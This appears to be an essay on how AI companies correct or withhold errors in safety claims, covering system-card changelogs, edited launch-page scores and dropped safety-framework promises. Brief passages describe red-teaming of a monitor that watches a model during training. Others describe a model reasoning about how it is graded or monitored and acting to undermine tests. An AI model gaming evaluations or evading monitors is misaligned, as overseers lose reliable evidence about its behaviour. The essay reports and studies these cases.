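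*Self-correction in science* (2022) found that retraction cut a paper's citations by more than half, while other studies suggest that a failed replication has a much weaker effect, if any. A scientist can therefore lose far fewer citations by ignoring a critic than by agreeing and retracting the paper. A company may be similarly tempted to ignore an outsider who fails to reproduce its result.

### How scientists expect others to judge them

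Fear of a bad reaction can keep people quiet even if the fear is exaggerated. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had tried and failed to replicate a finding, which was either their own or another scientist's. In half of the scenarios the original scientist then conceded online that the finding looked wrong, and in the other half the scientist insisted that the effect was still real. Participants rated the damage to the scientist's reputation from 1 (least) to 5 (most).

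Scientists who imagined themselves in trouble expected a score of 2.87, while those who judged another scientist gave 2.24. Admitting the error helped, as this second group gave an average of 2.09 to a scientist who admitted it and 2.38 to one who did not.

The study had no comparison group in which the finding replicated, so it cannot show that a failed replication is harmless. Most participants were psychologists, and many came through Twitter, where enthusiasm for replication may have been unusually high. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (2022) argues that scientists' worries may be justified, citing a survey in which Americans evaluated a researcher before and after a failed replication.

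A bigger limitation for a company deciding whether to volunteer an error is that everybody in the scenario already knew about the failed replication. The scientist could concede or deny the problem, but could not keep it secret. The result therefore supports conceding once a critic has published convincing evidence, but provides little evidence about disclosing an error that only the company knows about.

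Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021), in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, studied errors of that private kind. They invited psychologists to publish statements about their own findings that they no longer believed because of mistakes they had made, and received statements about 13 studies. In their anonymous survey of 316 scientists, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings, but only 17% of those cases were on the public record. Most of those disclosures were in a later paper, a talk or a social media post, where a reader of the original article would not see them.

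The scientists who had kept quiet could give several reasons:

| Reason for not disclosing | Share who gave it |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
| Concern for co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to publish it | 25% |
| Uncertainty about how to communicate it | 25% |
| Worry about how others would see it | 24% |

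The sample was not representative, and people may not like to admit that they were protecting their reputations. Still, doubt ranked first among the reasons given, and fear of other people's judgement ranked last. Doubt could easily have the same effect in a company. An engineer who suspects a scoring bug needs time to confirm it, and a manager with a new model to launch may prefer to spend that time on other work. A company could publish a qualification as soon as it has serious doubts, much as journals publish expressions of concern, rather than wait for certainty.

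Two of the published statements describe problems that could also occur in AI testing. Julia Strand, who studies how people understand speech in noise, was trying to replicate and extend the work when she discovered that a programming error had delayed the timer in one condition and produced the whole effect. The journal published a corrected article and linked to it from the original. Simine Vazire admitted to running many more analyses than a paper reported and picking the most striking ones. Readers of that paper could not have discovered this themselves, because the published numbers were real. An AI company that ran ten versions of a test and reported only the best result would be equally hard to catch.

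### What a restatement costs a company

A listed company publishes a restatement when it corrects its earlier accounts. Palmrose, Richardson and Scholz (2004), in *Determinants of Market Reactions to Restatement Announcements*, studied 403 restatements from 1995 to 1999. Share prices fell by about 9% on average over two days, after allowing for movements in the wider market.

Palmrose and her co-authors found that a company's share price fell further after a restatement of its accounts if management or the auditor had prompted it, or if it involved fraud. This seems to contradict the finding that scientists protect their other work by reporting their own errors. But the errors may have differed in seriousness. Regulators sometimes ask for a technical change in how a company books an expense, while managers seldom reopen their own accounts unless they have found something serious.

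A later study, *Short- and Long-Term Share Price Reaction to Announcements of Financial Restatements*, found that share prices fell much less, by an average of about 1.6% over three days, across 553 restatements by 437 companies. The reaction again differed by who had prompted the restatement (the company, its auditor or the American stock market regulator), and it also differed between companies that restated once and those that did so repeatedly. The average fall may have been smaller because restatements had become more common and more often concerned minor matters.

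A window of two or three days can also miss much of the loss. In the later study, the companies' shares did 9.6% worse than expected in the year before the announcement and underperformed by a further 22% over the following four years. Investors may have suspected trouble early and penalised the companies for years. But companies in financial difficulty are also more likely to have errors in their accounts, so their shares might have done badly without any restatement.

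The threat of lawsuits probably explains part of the fall in share price when a company admits an error. *The Circumstances and Legal Consequences of Non-GAAP Reporting* (Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) found that share prices fell by 22% on the announcement at companies that shareholders sued, compared with 4% at the rest. Investors seem to have predicted fairly well which errors would end up in court, although a large fall in the share price is itself a reason to sue.

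### How far this applies to AI companies

All these studies cover only errors that became public. An AI company with an undisclosed error wants to compare admitting it with staying silent, but researchers cannot measure what happened to scientists and companies whose errors nobody discovered. The restatement studies also compare disclosed errors only with one another, and the law requires a listed company to restate its accounts when it finds a material error. They therefore cannot show how investors would treat a company that volunteered bad news it was free to withhold.

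Investors also learn from a restatement that a company earned less than they thought, so its shares should fall even if nobody blames it for the error. A corrected refusal rate doesn't change past earnings. It can reduce future sales if customers chose the model for its safety, but many customers care more about price and ability. The 9% fall is therefore a poor guide to what correcting a system card would cost an AI company. Share prices are unlikely to provide a better guide soon. Google's parent company and Meta are listed, but both earn most of their money from advertising, so even a serious correction to a model card might not visibly move their shares.

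The retraction studies are closer to a system card, because they concern published claims about evidence. But a scientist who retracts one paper typically has 26 others. An AI company may depend on one or two flagship models for most of its income, so an error that forces it to withdraw one harms it far more than a retraction harms a scientist. Admitting the error protected scientists' other work, though the retracted paper lost its readers either way. A company benefits in the same way only if it can withstand losing the model, or if the error is small enough for the model to stay on sale.

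The audiences also differ in how well they can judge an error. Scientists reading a retraction notice can often tell a contaminated sample from a fabricated one. A hospital or bank choosing a chatbot may not know whether a mistake in a refusal test was careless or ordinary, and may prefer a supplier that has published no corrections.

The finding that people expect harsher judgement than they get is probably the one that applies best to AI companies. A company's staff have the same reasons as a scientist to dwell on the worst reactions. If they overestimate the harm from admitting errors, they will stay silent about some that the company would do better to correct.

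### Publication review at Google

Large AI companies review their researchers' papers before release, partly to protect trade secrets and personal data. The same review lets managers hold back findings that would embarrass the company, even when it has not yet published any claim to correct.

In December 2020 Dastin and Dave reported for Reuters (*Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*) that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. One manager asked for a positive tone in a paper on systems that recommend content, and the researchers then removed all references to Google products. An earlier draft had mentioned YouTube, which Google owns.

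The same month, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work and did not meet the company's standard for publication. The paper still appeared at a conference in 2021. In February 2021, Google told its staff it would change its review procedures.

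In April 2025, the Financial Times spoke to seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The laboratory had introduced a tougher review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, according to Nolan's summary of the newspaper's report in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). Researchers found it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in products or give away valuable techniques. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute.

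Holding back evidence that a product performs badly is more worrying than keeping a training technique secret, which is ordinary commercial behaviour and tells us little about a company's honesty. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, also summarising the Financial Times, reports that researchers said Google had held back work showing weaker performance by its own models, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If Google had wanted only to look better than its rivals, it would have published the research on OpenAI, so it may also have wanted to avoid a public quarrel.

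Tight control over publication can make it harder for a company to attract and keep staff. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a firm that tracks technical staff, showing that DeepMind was hiring about twelve researchers and engineers for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki suggests that the publication rules made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research. But rivals were also offering very large salaries and shares, and current and former staff complained about a wider shift from open-ended science to products. The rules may have contributed to the decline, but the figures can't show by how much.

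### Departures and dismissals at OpenAI

Similar complaints came from OpenAI's economic research team in late 2025. Four people told the magazine WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. They said this had contributed to at least two departures. The economist Tom Cunningham, who was one of those who left, described in his parting message a tension between rigorous analysis and working as the company's "de facto advocacy arm".

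Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects but, having put AI into the world, had to build solutions as well as describe problems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), a spokesperson denied that the company suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. OpenAI also supports outside economists through a research exchange, whose first group includes 14 individuals and teams. Whether the exchange answers the complaint depends on whether these economists can publish unwelcome results without OpenAI's approval.

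Kwon's argument has some merit, since a company can do more about a problem than an academic can. But it becomes dangerous if staff take it to mean that they shouldn't publish a problem until somebody has solved it. The findings the public most needs may be about problems with no known fix. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that such findings may have trouble passing a laboratory's publication review because an unsolved problem looks bad. It also suggests that a company might keep quiet about a new safety method because critics would ask why it wasn't paying to use it.

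OpenAI's reporting lines give some support to the economists' complaint. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a veteran of political damage control. A research team under him has good reason to wonder how its superiors will receive a pessimistic paper about jobs. The team published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That may well be right, but readers would trust it more if they were confident OpenAI would have published the opposite result.

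Papers may also be delayed or go unpublished because many people have to review them. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, left in 2024 and wrote that the company reviewed its publications "from so many different angles" that it was hard to publish on every important topic. Each reviewer may have had a sensible objection, and enough such objections can stop a paper even if no one is trying to suppress it.

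In the most serious recent dispute, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff in autumn 2026. They had helped investigate a hack involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The three published a letter, and they allege that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI disputes this and said that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

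Both accounts could be partly true, because people who think the public should know about a danger may share information their employer has told them to protect. The case is weaker evidence of withheld research than the economists' complaints, since it concerns how staff spoke out and handled information rather than a blocked paper. But it may still discourage future corrections, because employees who see that colleagues who criticised the company lost their jobs, whatever the reason, may be less willing to press for an unwelcome disclosure.

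ABC15 reports that Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, resigned in 2026 with a letter suggesting that it was hard to make sure that principles truly guided actions. His complaint is too general to be good evidence that Anthropic withholds findings.

Together, the cases make it likely that commercial interests have influenced publication at Google and OpenAI. They don't show how often this happened or whether it affected safety research as much as economic research. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous or departing staff, who saw the process from inside but may have had grievances. The companies' denials are too general to refute their accounts. OpenAI could have expanded its economic team and still held back particular papers.

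### Delayed, softened and unpublished findings

A delayed paper may give outsiders all the information they need, but too late to be useful. If researchers find a weakness in a safeguard soon after a launch and the company imposes a six-month embargo, many customers may have moved to a newer model before they can read about it. Meanwhile, the original system card remains uncorrected. Some delays are justified, because publishing a way around a safeguard before the company has fixed it would help attackers. An embargo that continues after the fix is harder to defend on those grounds.

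A softened paper appears on time, and its numbers may all be accurate, but it leaves readers less worried than the evidence warrants. If researchers remove the product's name from a study on harmful recommendations, as happened at Google, readers can no longer tell which company has a problem to fix. Nobody can point to a false sentence, so a demand for a correction is easy to refuse. Outsiders usually discover the softening only if someone leaks a draft.

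If a company never publishes a finding, it has no public claim about that finding to correct, and errors in its earlier claims can stay hidden. Suppose two companies have each published 20 safety claims, four of them false, and each company's researchers discover all four errors. Company A publishes all the new research and corrects three of the claims. Company B publishes only one of the new studies and corrects the claim it disproves.

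| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 4 | 4 |
| Errors that outsiders learn about | 4 | 1 |
| Claims corrected | 3 | 1 |
| Correction rate that outsiders calculate | 75% | 100% |
| False claims still standing | 1 | 3 |

Company B has the better correction record, but its claims are less accurate, so a journalist who compared the two correction records would praise the wrong company. Company A could have made its record look better by suppressing the study that disproved its one uncorrected claim.

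Medicine shows how large this distortion can be. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with the American drug regulator's records of 74 trials. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive, and three were published as unfavourable or doubtful. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the regulator considered 51% of all the trials positive.

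Turner and colleagues could count the missing and softened results only because companies had registered their trials with the regulator before anyone knew the outcomes. Outsiders have no comparable list of the safety tests that AI companies run.

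## Recording changes to system cards, launch pages, papers and safety policies

Outsiders cannot see a full list of an AI company's tests, but they can track how the company changes a claim after publishing it. Anthropic and OpenAI now put a changelog at the front of some system cards, while launch pages, research papers and safety frameworks follow different conventions. The company decides which changes to list and how to describe them, so readers can check a changelog only if somebody has kept the old text.

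### Anthropic's changelogs

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview came out on 7 April, and the company listed four changes to it the next day. It fixed two typos in model names. It removed a quotation credited to Mythos Preview that actually came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. It renamed a capability index so readers would not confuse the in-house version with a public leaderboard. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model's welfare, to match the latest version of the group's report.

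The quotation appeared among anecdotes about the model's behaviour, so no test result depended on it. The Eleos correction is harder to judge because Anthropic did not publish the old findings next to the new ones, so a reader would have to compare two copies of the card to see what changed. The correction hardly matters if Eleos only reworded a sentence, but if it added a concern, people who read the card on the first day got too favourable an account of an outside review.

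Anthropic made more important changes on 10 April to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate assessment of the danger that Mythos Preview might cause serious harm by acting against its developers' intentions. Part of the argument relies on a system that monitors the model's behaviour during training. Anthropic had red-teamed that system, meaning it had deliberately tried to defeat it. It now clarified that the red-teamers had attacked one key component rather than the whole system, and which datasets they had used.

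A test of one component cannot show how much bad behaviour the whole system catches. If the component flags 90%, the system might catch less because some warnings never reach a person, or more because another component catches what the first one misses. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, but the limit on the test already existed when the report came out. If a reasonable reader would have thought the test covered the whole system, the change was a correction. Anthropic kept its overall rating of "very low, but higher than for previous models".

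The company also narrowed two passages about future risk, explaining that they concerned failures similar to those already seen in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks. In the revised introduction, Anthropic sees "an achievable path to significant improvement" for at least the failures it has identified. Readers could easily have taken a broader version of that sentence as optimism about alignment in general. Of the other two entries, one replaced a reference to a specific evaluation with "our evaluations" in a section on keeping secrets, and the other added page numbers.

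Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 records one change, dated 3 June, six days after publication. In a passage on tests with several AI agents working together, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A score achieved without a limit is less impressive than the same score with one, and harder to compare with results from tests that have a limit. Anthropic printed the old and new wording, which makes the change easy to check, but did not explain how the mistake happened.

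The longest of these changelogs is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic published the card on 9 June and added seven entries to the changelog on 11 June and three on 25 June. Most of the 11 June changes were minor. Anthropic credited the Center for AI Safety for its part in a biology test, fixed an error in the description of a figure on model welfare, and corrected some chart labels from "Mythos" to "Fable". It also changed the setting reported for Fable 5's best result on a business simulation from "max effort" to "high effort", adopted American spelling and tidied the formatting.

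The remaining entry of 11 June was about a safeguard for requests for help with developing advanced language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's original description of interventions that "limit Claude's effectiveness" on such requests. After a public dispute, Anthropic changed the safeguard so that these requests go to an older Opus model and the company's apps tell the user. The new text describes a changed product, so this was an update rather than a correction. Anthropic kept a labelled account of the first version in the chapter on model welfare, but rewrote the main description and deleted a footnote about alignment under the old safeguard. A customer who used Fable 5 in its first two days would now need Willison's quotation or a saved copy to read the original description.

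On 25 June, Anthropic changed the alignment risk level in the executive summary from "low" to "very low", to match the detailed section. In the 11 June version, which is still on an outside website, Anthropic (2026) wrote "low" in the summary but "very low" in the findings a few pages later. This supports the company's explanation that the summary was wrong. The change was still material, because many people read only the summary, which had misstated the risk level for 16 days. The change also made the model look safer, so Anthropic had no commercial reason to resist it.

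Anthropic raised the rating back to "low" in its August reassessment, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 repeated that rating on 1 September. The June change fixed a slip and the August change responded to new evidence, but someone who compared only the labels ("low" in early June, "very low" in late June and "low" again in September) might conclude that Anthropic kept changing its mind. The older card's changelog ends on 25 June, so anyone who opens that card today finds "very low" and no reference to the reassessment.

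The other two entries of 25 June record a repaired link and a corrected description of BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design. Anthropic admitted that the earlier description included a grading change it had not yet made when it ran the published tests. The explanation is clear, but readers still don't know how much the new grading would have changed the scores.

The four documents have 19 entries in total, counting the safeguard rewrite as one. They fall into three groups: changes that meet the test for a material error, changes that don't, and changes that Anthropic described too briefly to judge.

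| Materiality | Entries | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Material (4) | Red-teaming covered one component; statements about future risk narrowed; Fable 5's safeguard replaced; alignment risk changed from "low" to "very low" | Each could change a reader's view of the danger or of the protections |
| Impossible to tell from the entry (3) | Eleos findings revised; one evaluation became "our evaluations"; description of a welfare figure corrected | Anthropic did not give enough of the old text |
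| Affects how to read a result, but probably not the risk (6) | Misattributed quotation; index renamed; token budget; chart labels; effort level; BenchCAD grading | A reader could have compared models wrongly or misread a test |
| Housekeeping (6) | Name typos; page numbers; credit for a contributor; spelling; formatting; broken link | No claim about the model changes |

Of the four material changes, the two from April weakened Anthropic's safety argument, the one from 25 June strengthened it, and the safeguard entry followed a product change. Four changes are too few to show whether the company corrects unflattering errors sooner, but the April ones show that it will publish changes that weaken its own safety argument.

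Anthropic made all of these changes within 16 days of publication. Staff and readers probably examine a card most closely when it is new, so many errors should be found early. But some take months to find, and Anthropic may report those elsewhere. For instance, the Mythos Preview card has a section on updates to previous models' scores. Someone who reads only the earlier model's card will not know to look there.

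Automated tracking helps a little. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that monitors changes to company documents, compared copies of the Claude Sonnet 5 card from 8 and 14 July and counted 251 modified sentences. The later copy had a new changelog for an update on 10 July, but ConductAtlas found no apparent change to the safety conclusions, as many of the edits concerned spacing, punctuation and page numbers. The count alone is almost useless, because changing one word in a risk rating matters more than hundreds of punctuation edits.

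### How the other companies mark changes

OpenAI has marked changes to its system cards in several ways. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has no changelog at the top, but a note inside records that the company added the chapter on chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer) in April 2026, more than eight months after publication. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has both a changelog heading and a dated note beside some new tests of resistance to attack. A note beside the changed passage is useful for readers who arrive there from a search engine, while a list at the top is better for those who read the card at launch and want to know what is new.

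Sometimes OpenAI publishes a separate document instead. It gave the GPT-5.6 preview its own card and promised an updated one for the general release. When it changed the models in ChatGPT a month after that release, it described them in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) and distinguished the July and August versions by name. This keeps the evidence for each version separate, but customers have to know which version they are using to find the right card.

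The GPT-6 Astra card has OpenAI's most informative changelog, with six entries from September 2026. On 9 September, six days after launch, OpenAI added an explanation of which alignment tests it had built after training and how one of them, a test designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, related to that training. That relationship matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training and still behave badly elsewhere. OpenAI also warned that the lack of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable across settings. This warning was a material qualification because better alignment was among the launch's main claims.

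The second entry from that day concerned "metagaming", OpenAI's term for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it. OpenAI renamed the section to stress that it could measure only reasoning the model had written out. It also distinguished this reasoning from cases where the model acts on it in a way that undermines the test, and gave examples of each. It removed a chart comparing models "to reduce confusion". The new definitions are clearer, but readers who relied on the chart can no longer find it in the card or learn why it was confusing.

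On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the earlier evaluation incorrectly. This is the only one of the six changelog entries that plainly corrects a wrong result. The entry omits the old values, so readers cannot tell from it whether the scores rose or fell. In the other three entries, OpenAI announced appendices about newer products and updated versions of some alignment tests.

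Google usually prints a "last updated" date on its Gemini model cards and warns that it may revise them. Readers who see a new date know to look for a change, but they need an older copy to find it. Google has also posted technical reports on Gemini to the preprint server arXiv, which keeps earlier versions. xAI also dates its Grok cards and has put the date in the file's web address, so it could publish a revised card at a new address and leave the original in place.

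Meta has offered the best archive of the five for its open-weight Llama models, because it kept their cards on GitHub, a site for storing software. GitHub records each edit, so anyone can compare two versions line by line, though the record does not always include the reason for an edit. Meta's newer Muse models are closed, and reports that Meta posts as ordinary files on its website have no edit history unless the company adds one.

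Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI meets the medical journals' standard, which requires an archive of dated versions with prominent links between them. A PDF can partly make up for this. OpenAI also issued the GPT-5.6 card as a PDF dated 9 July, so anyone who saved it then has the launch text. But companies can replace files, and it seems unwise to rely on strangers to keep copies of documents that companies use to justify releasing powerful models.

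### The GPT-6 Astra launch page

OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra announcement shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, took it down, and put it back later that afternoon. Forlini compared the versions using snapshots from an internet archive. Five metrics had changed by 5:20 p.m., and some changed again by the next day.

| Score (%) | First version | First change | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
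| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2 | 2 | Back to 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2 | 9.4 | Back to 12.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8 | 78 | 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83 | 80.5 | Back to 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (OpenAI's version) | 5.5 | 11.5 | OpenAI considered restoring 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6 | 58.1 | None reported |
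| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5 | 56.4 | None reported |

The hallucination rate, the share of cases in which a model makes things up, is the closest of these scores to a safety claim. Before the change, the rate for Sol, Astra's predecessor, was 2.9 times Astra's. Afterward it was 4.7 times Astra's, but the gap between them had narrowed from 8 percentage points to 7.4. The change therefore made Astra's improvement over Sol look larger as a ratio and slightly smaller as a difference.

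Revisions to the scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed Astra's lead over Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, but its lead grew from 9.8 points to 19.6, then shrank to 14.6, about 50% larger than in the first version. Astra remained in first place throughout, though a customer might reasonably care whether its lead was 10 points or 20. Fable 5.1 began ahead of Sol, fell behind it and ended level with it.

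OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said it had corrected the page to show its best estimate of how the available models performed. Noise could easily explain the change in Astra's coding score from 57.7% to 57.9%, but it explains the drop of nearly ten points for Fable 5.1 less well. Companies usually copy rivals' scores from published leaderboards, and copying adds no noise. OpenAI may have changed the source or setting, but it did not say so on the page.

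Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions to get the highest score. They pointed out that a company can do this very quickly and that it helps with marketing. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology news site The Next Web (TNW) acknowledged the exceptions but judged that the changes mostly favoured OpenAI.

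There were substantial exceptions, so if somebody was manipulating the scores, they were not doing it consistently. Both Anthropic scores on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, went up. Sol's score on ExploitBench, a hacking test, more than doubled, which made Astra's improvement over it look smaller. OpenAI considered undoing that change because the higher score came from a level of reasoning that customers could not buy. At least one fix therefore made the page less representative of an available model, the opposite of OpenAI's stated aim.

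Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that some scores change because the model version, computing budget and grading are often still changing in the last days before a launch. The evidence fits a rushed process at least as well as a deliberate attempt to mislead. But OpenAI weakened its defence by giving three accounts of why it had taken the page down. It first blamed a software bug, then an internet outage, and finally said it could not disclose the reason, but that it had nothing to do with the scores.

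Whatever the motive, these were silent edits. A journalist who copied the 2% hallucination rate that afternoon would not have been told that it had gone back to 4.2%. Chen wanted companies to report what had changed about a test whenever they revised a score, and one dated line under the table would have met that request. OpenAI began its changelog for the Astra system card less than a week later, but the changelog doesn't cover the launch page.

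A page may also need a correction if it compares an accurate number with the wrong thing. Astra scored 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's harness (the software that gives a model its tools and memory), but 62.7% with the standard one. TNW had compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. It told readers that it had failed to mention the different harnesses, and gave the fair comparison of 62.7% to 7.8%. Astra's improvement was still very large, so the correction only slightly weakened the argument.

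Launch pages also exist in several languages. The Lithuanian version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page repeats the ARC-AGI-3 score and rounds the mathematics score to 98%. If OpenAI corrects a number in English, it also has to update the translations.

### Corrections to research papers

Changes to research papers are better recorded, because arXiv keeps and numbers each version. The ordinary link opens the latest version, while a link with a version number always opens the same text. If an author withdraws a paper, the earlier versions stay available. But arXiv does not require authors to explain a revision, and many leave only a comment such as "fixed typos" or nothing at all, so readers may have to compare two long versions to find the change.

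An erratum (a notice of a specific error) saves readers from having to work out what changed. Anthropic researchers added one to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 paper on how small language models work internally, after they discovered a bug in their software. They explained that the bug affected one diagram and that the parts of the model interacted more than the researchers had thought. Readers could see which conclusion to revise, and the rest of the paper was unchanged.

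A new study can change how much confidence people should have in an old one even if nobody finds an error. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many features, ideally ones a person can understand, such as "legal language" or "flattery". The team had invested heavily in the method, and in 2024 it had released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of sparse autoencoders, partly to help safety researchers.

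The team tested whether the features could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, and compared them with a linear probe, a much simpler classifier that works directly on the model's internal activity. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of requests it had not seen in training. Classifiers built from the autoencoder's features did worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team concluded that it should give autoencoders a lower priority, though they might still be useful for exploring what a model has learned.

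The post is closest to a qualification, because it lowers confidence in a method that the team had promoted. It does not count as a correction, because the team did not report that its measurements in the Gemma Scope paper were wrong or withdraw the tools. A hope that a method will prove useful does not become a false claim when the method fails. If Google had written in a model card that its autoencoders reliably detected harmful requests, and the new tests had shown that they never did, the card would have needed a correction.

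The post does count as self-correction in the looser sense scientists use, in which researchers test their own ideas and tell others when they fail. It is also evidence that Google published some unwelcome findings in 2025, when its researchers complained that publishing had become harder. But it is fairly weak evidence about safety claims for products, because the finding hurt a research programme rather than Gemini and probably saved other laboratories from wasting effort. A company can publish such a finding much more easily than it can admit that a deployed safeguard does not work.

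Someone who finds the original paper through a search may never see a follow-up post. The team that writes one can also upload a new version of the paper that links to the post, which takes a few minutes on a preprint server.

### Withdrawn promises in safety frameworks

Companies change their safety frameworks as they learn more, and some promises should be dropped. A test may no longer be informative, or a rule may prevent a useful safeguard. Readers need to know which promises a company has dropped, because otherwise they may keep relying on them.

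OpenAI published a list of changes with its revised Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It announced, for example, that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promised to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the list omitted a change to the testing requirements. The 2023 version had called for tests on models that OpenAI had fine-tuned, or trained further, to bring out dangerous abilities. The new version required these tests only if OpenAI planned to release the model's weights, the numbers needed to run and modify it.

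Adler accepted that people could disagree about whether the tests were necessary, but objected mainly that OpenAI had not been clear about dropping the commitment. Four months later, OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 card that its tests for dangerous abilities still included some custom training, such as to create a version of the model that does not refuse requests. A company may keep doing something it no longer promises to do, but if it then stops, outsiders can't call that a breach.

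Anthropic's original safety policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, with stricter protections for more dangerous models. The company promised to define the tests for level 4 before it first trained a model that reached level 3. It dropped this promise in a later version of the policy, as the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. By then Anthropic had described some abilities that would require stronger protections than level 3, but had not fully specified those protections.

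Anthropic's summary of the policy's history did not highlight the change, but it linked to a marked-up comparison of the two versions where a careful reader could find it, as Lovely's updated article acknowledged. This is better than an omission with no record, since anyone could check the company's account. It is still weak notice, because a policy can have hundreds of small changes between versions and readers rely on the summary to point out the important ones.

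In February 2026, Anthropic openly withdrew its promise to keep its own models' risks acceptably low, pausing training or deployment if necessary, whatever its rivals did. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that halting its training would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead.

Six weeks later, Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities. It noted in the system card that its scaling policy had not required this. A supporter could cite the decision as evidence that Anthropic remains cautious without a binding promise. A critic could reply that the company might decide differently next time without having to explain a broken promise. I think one case is too little to conclude that both are right, but only the critic's point concerns the public record.

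A company can also redefine a threshold without dropping a promise. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and the card for Opus 4.8 prints the old and new definitions side by side. Under the old definition, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new definition is harder to meet in that the model must be able to stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists, but easier in that the weapon only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19.

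Anthropic called this a clarification and argued that its reasons for placing past models below the old threshold also placed them below the new one. Readers need that information, but it covers only past models. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but did not cross the new threshold. The old wording might have led to a different answer, depending on how destructive the weapons would be. Outsiders can at least raise this question because Anthropic published both definitions.

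Other companies have given less notice. In February 2025, Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. WIRED reported that Google had put a note above the original announcement saying it had updated its principles and directing readers to the latest version. The note did not identify the missing pledge. The same month, xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the revision in August. If a company says nothing after missing a deadline, readers can't tell whether it is late or has changed its mind.

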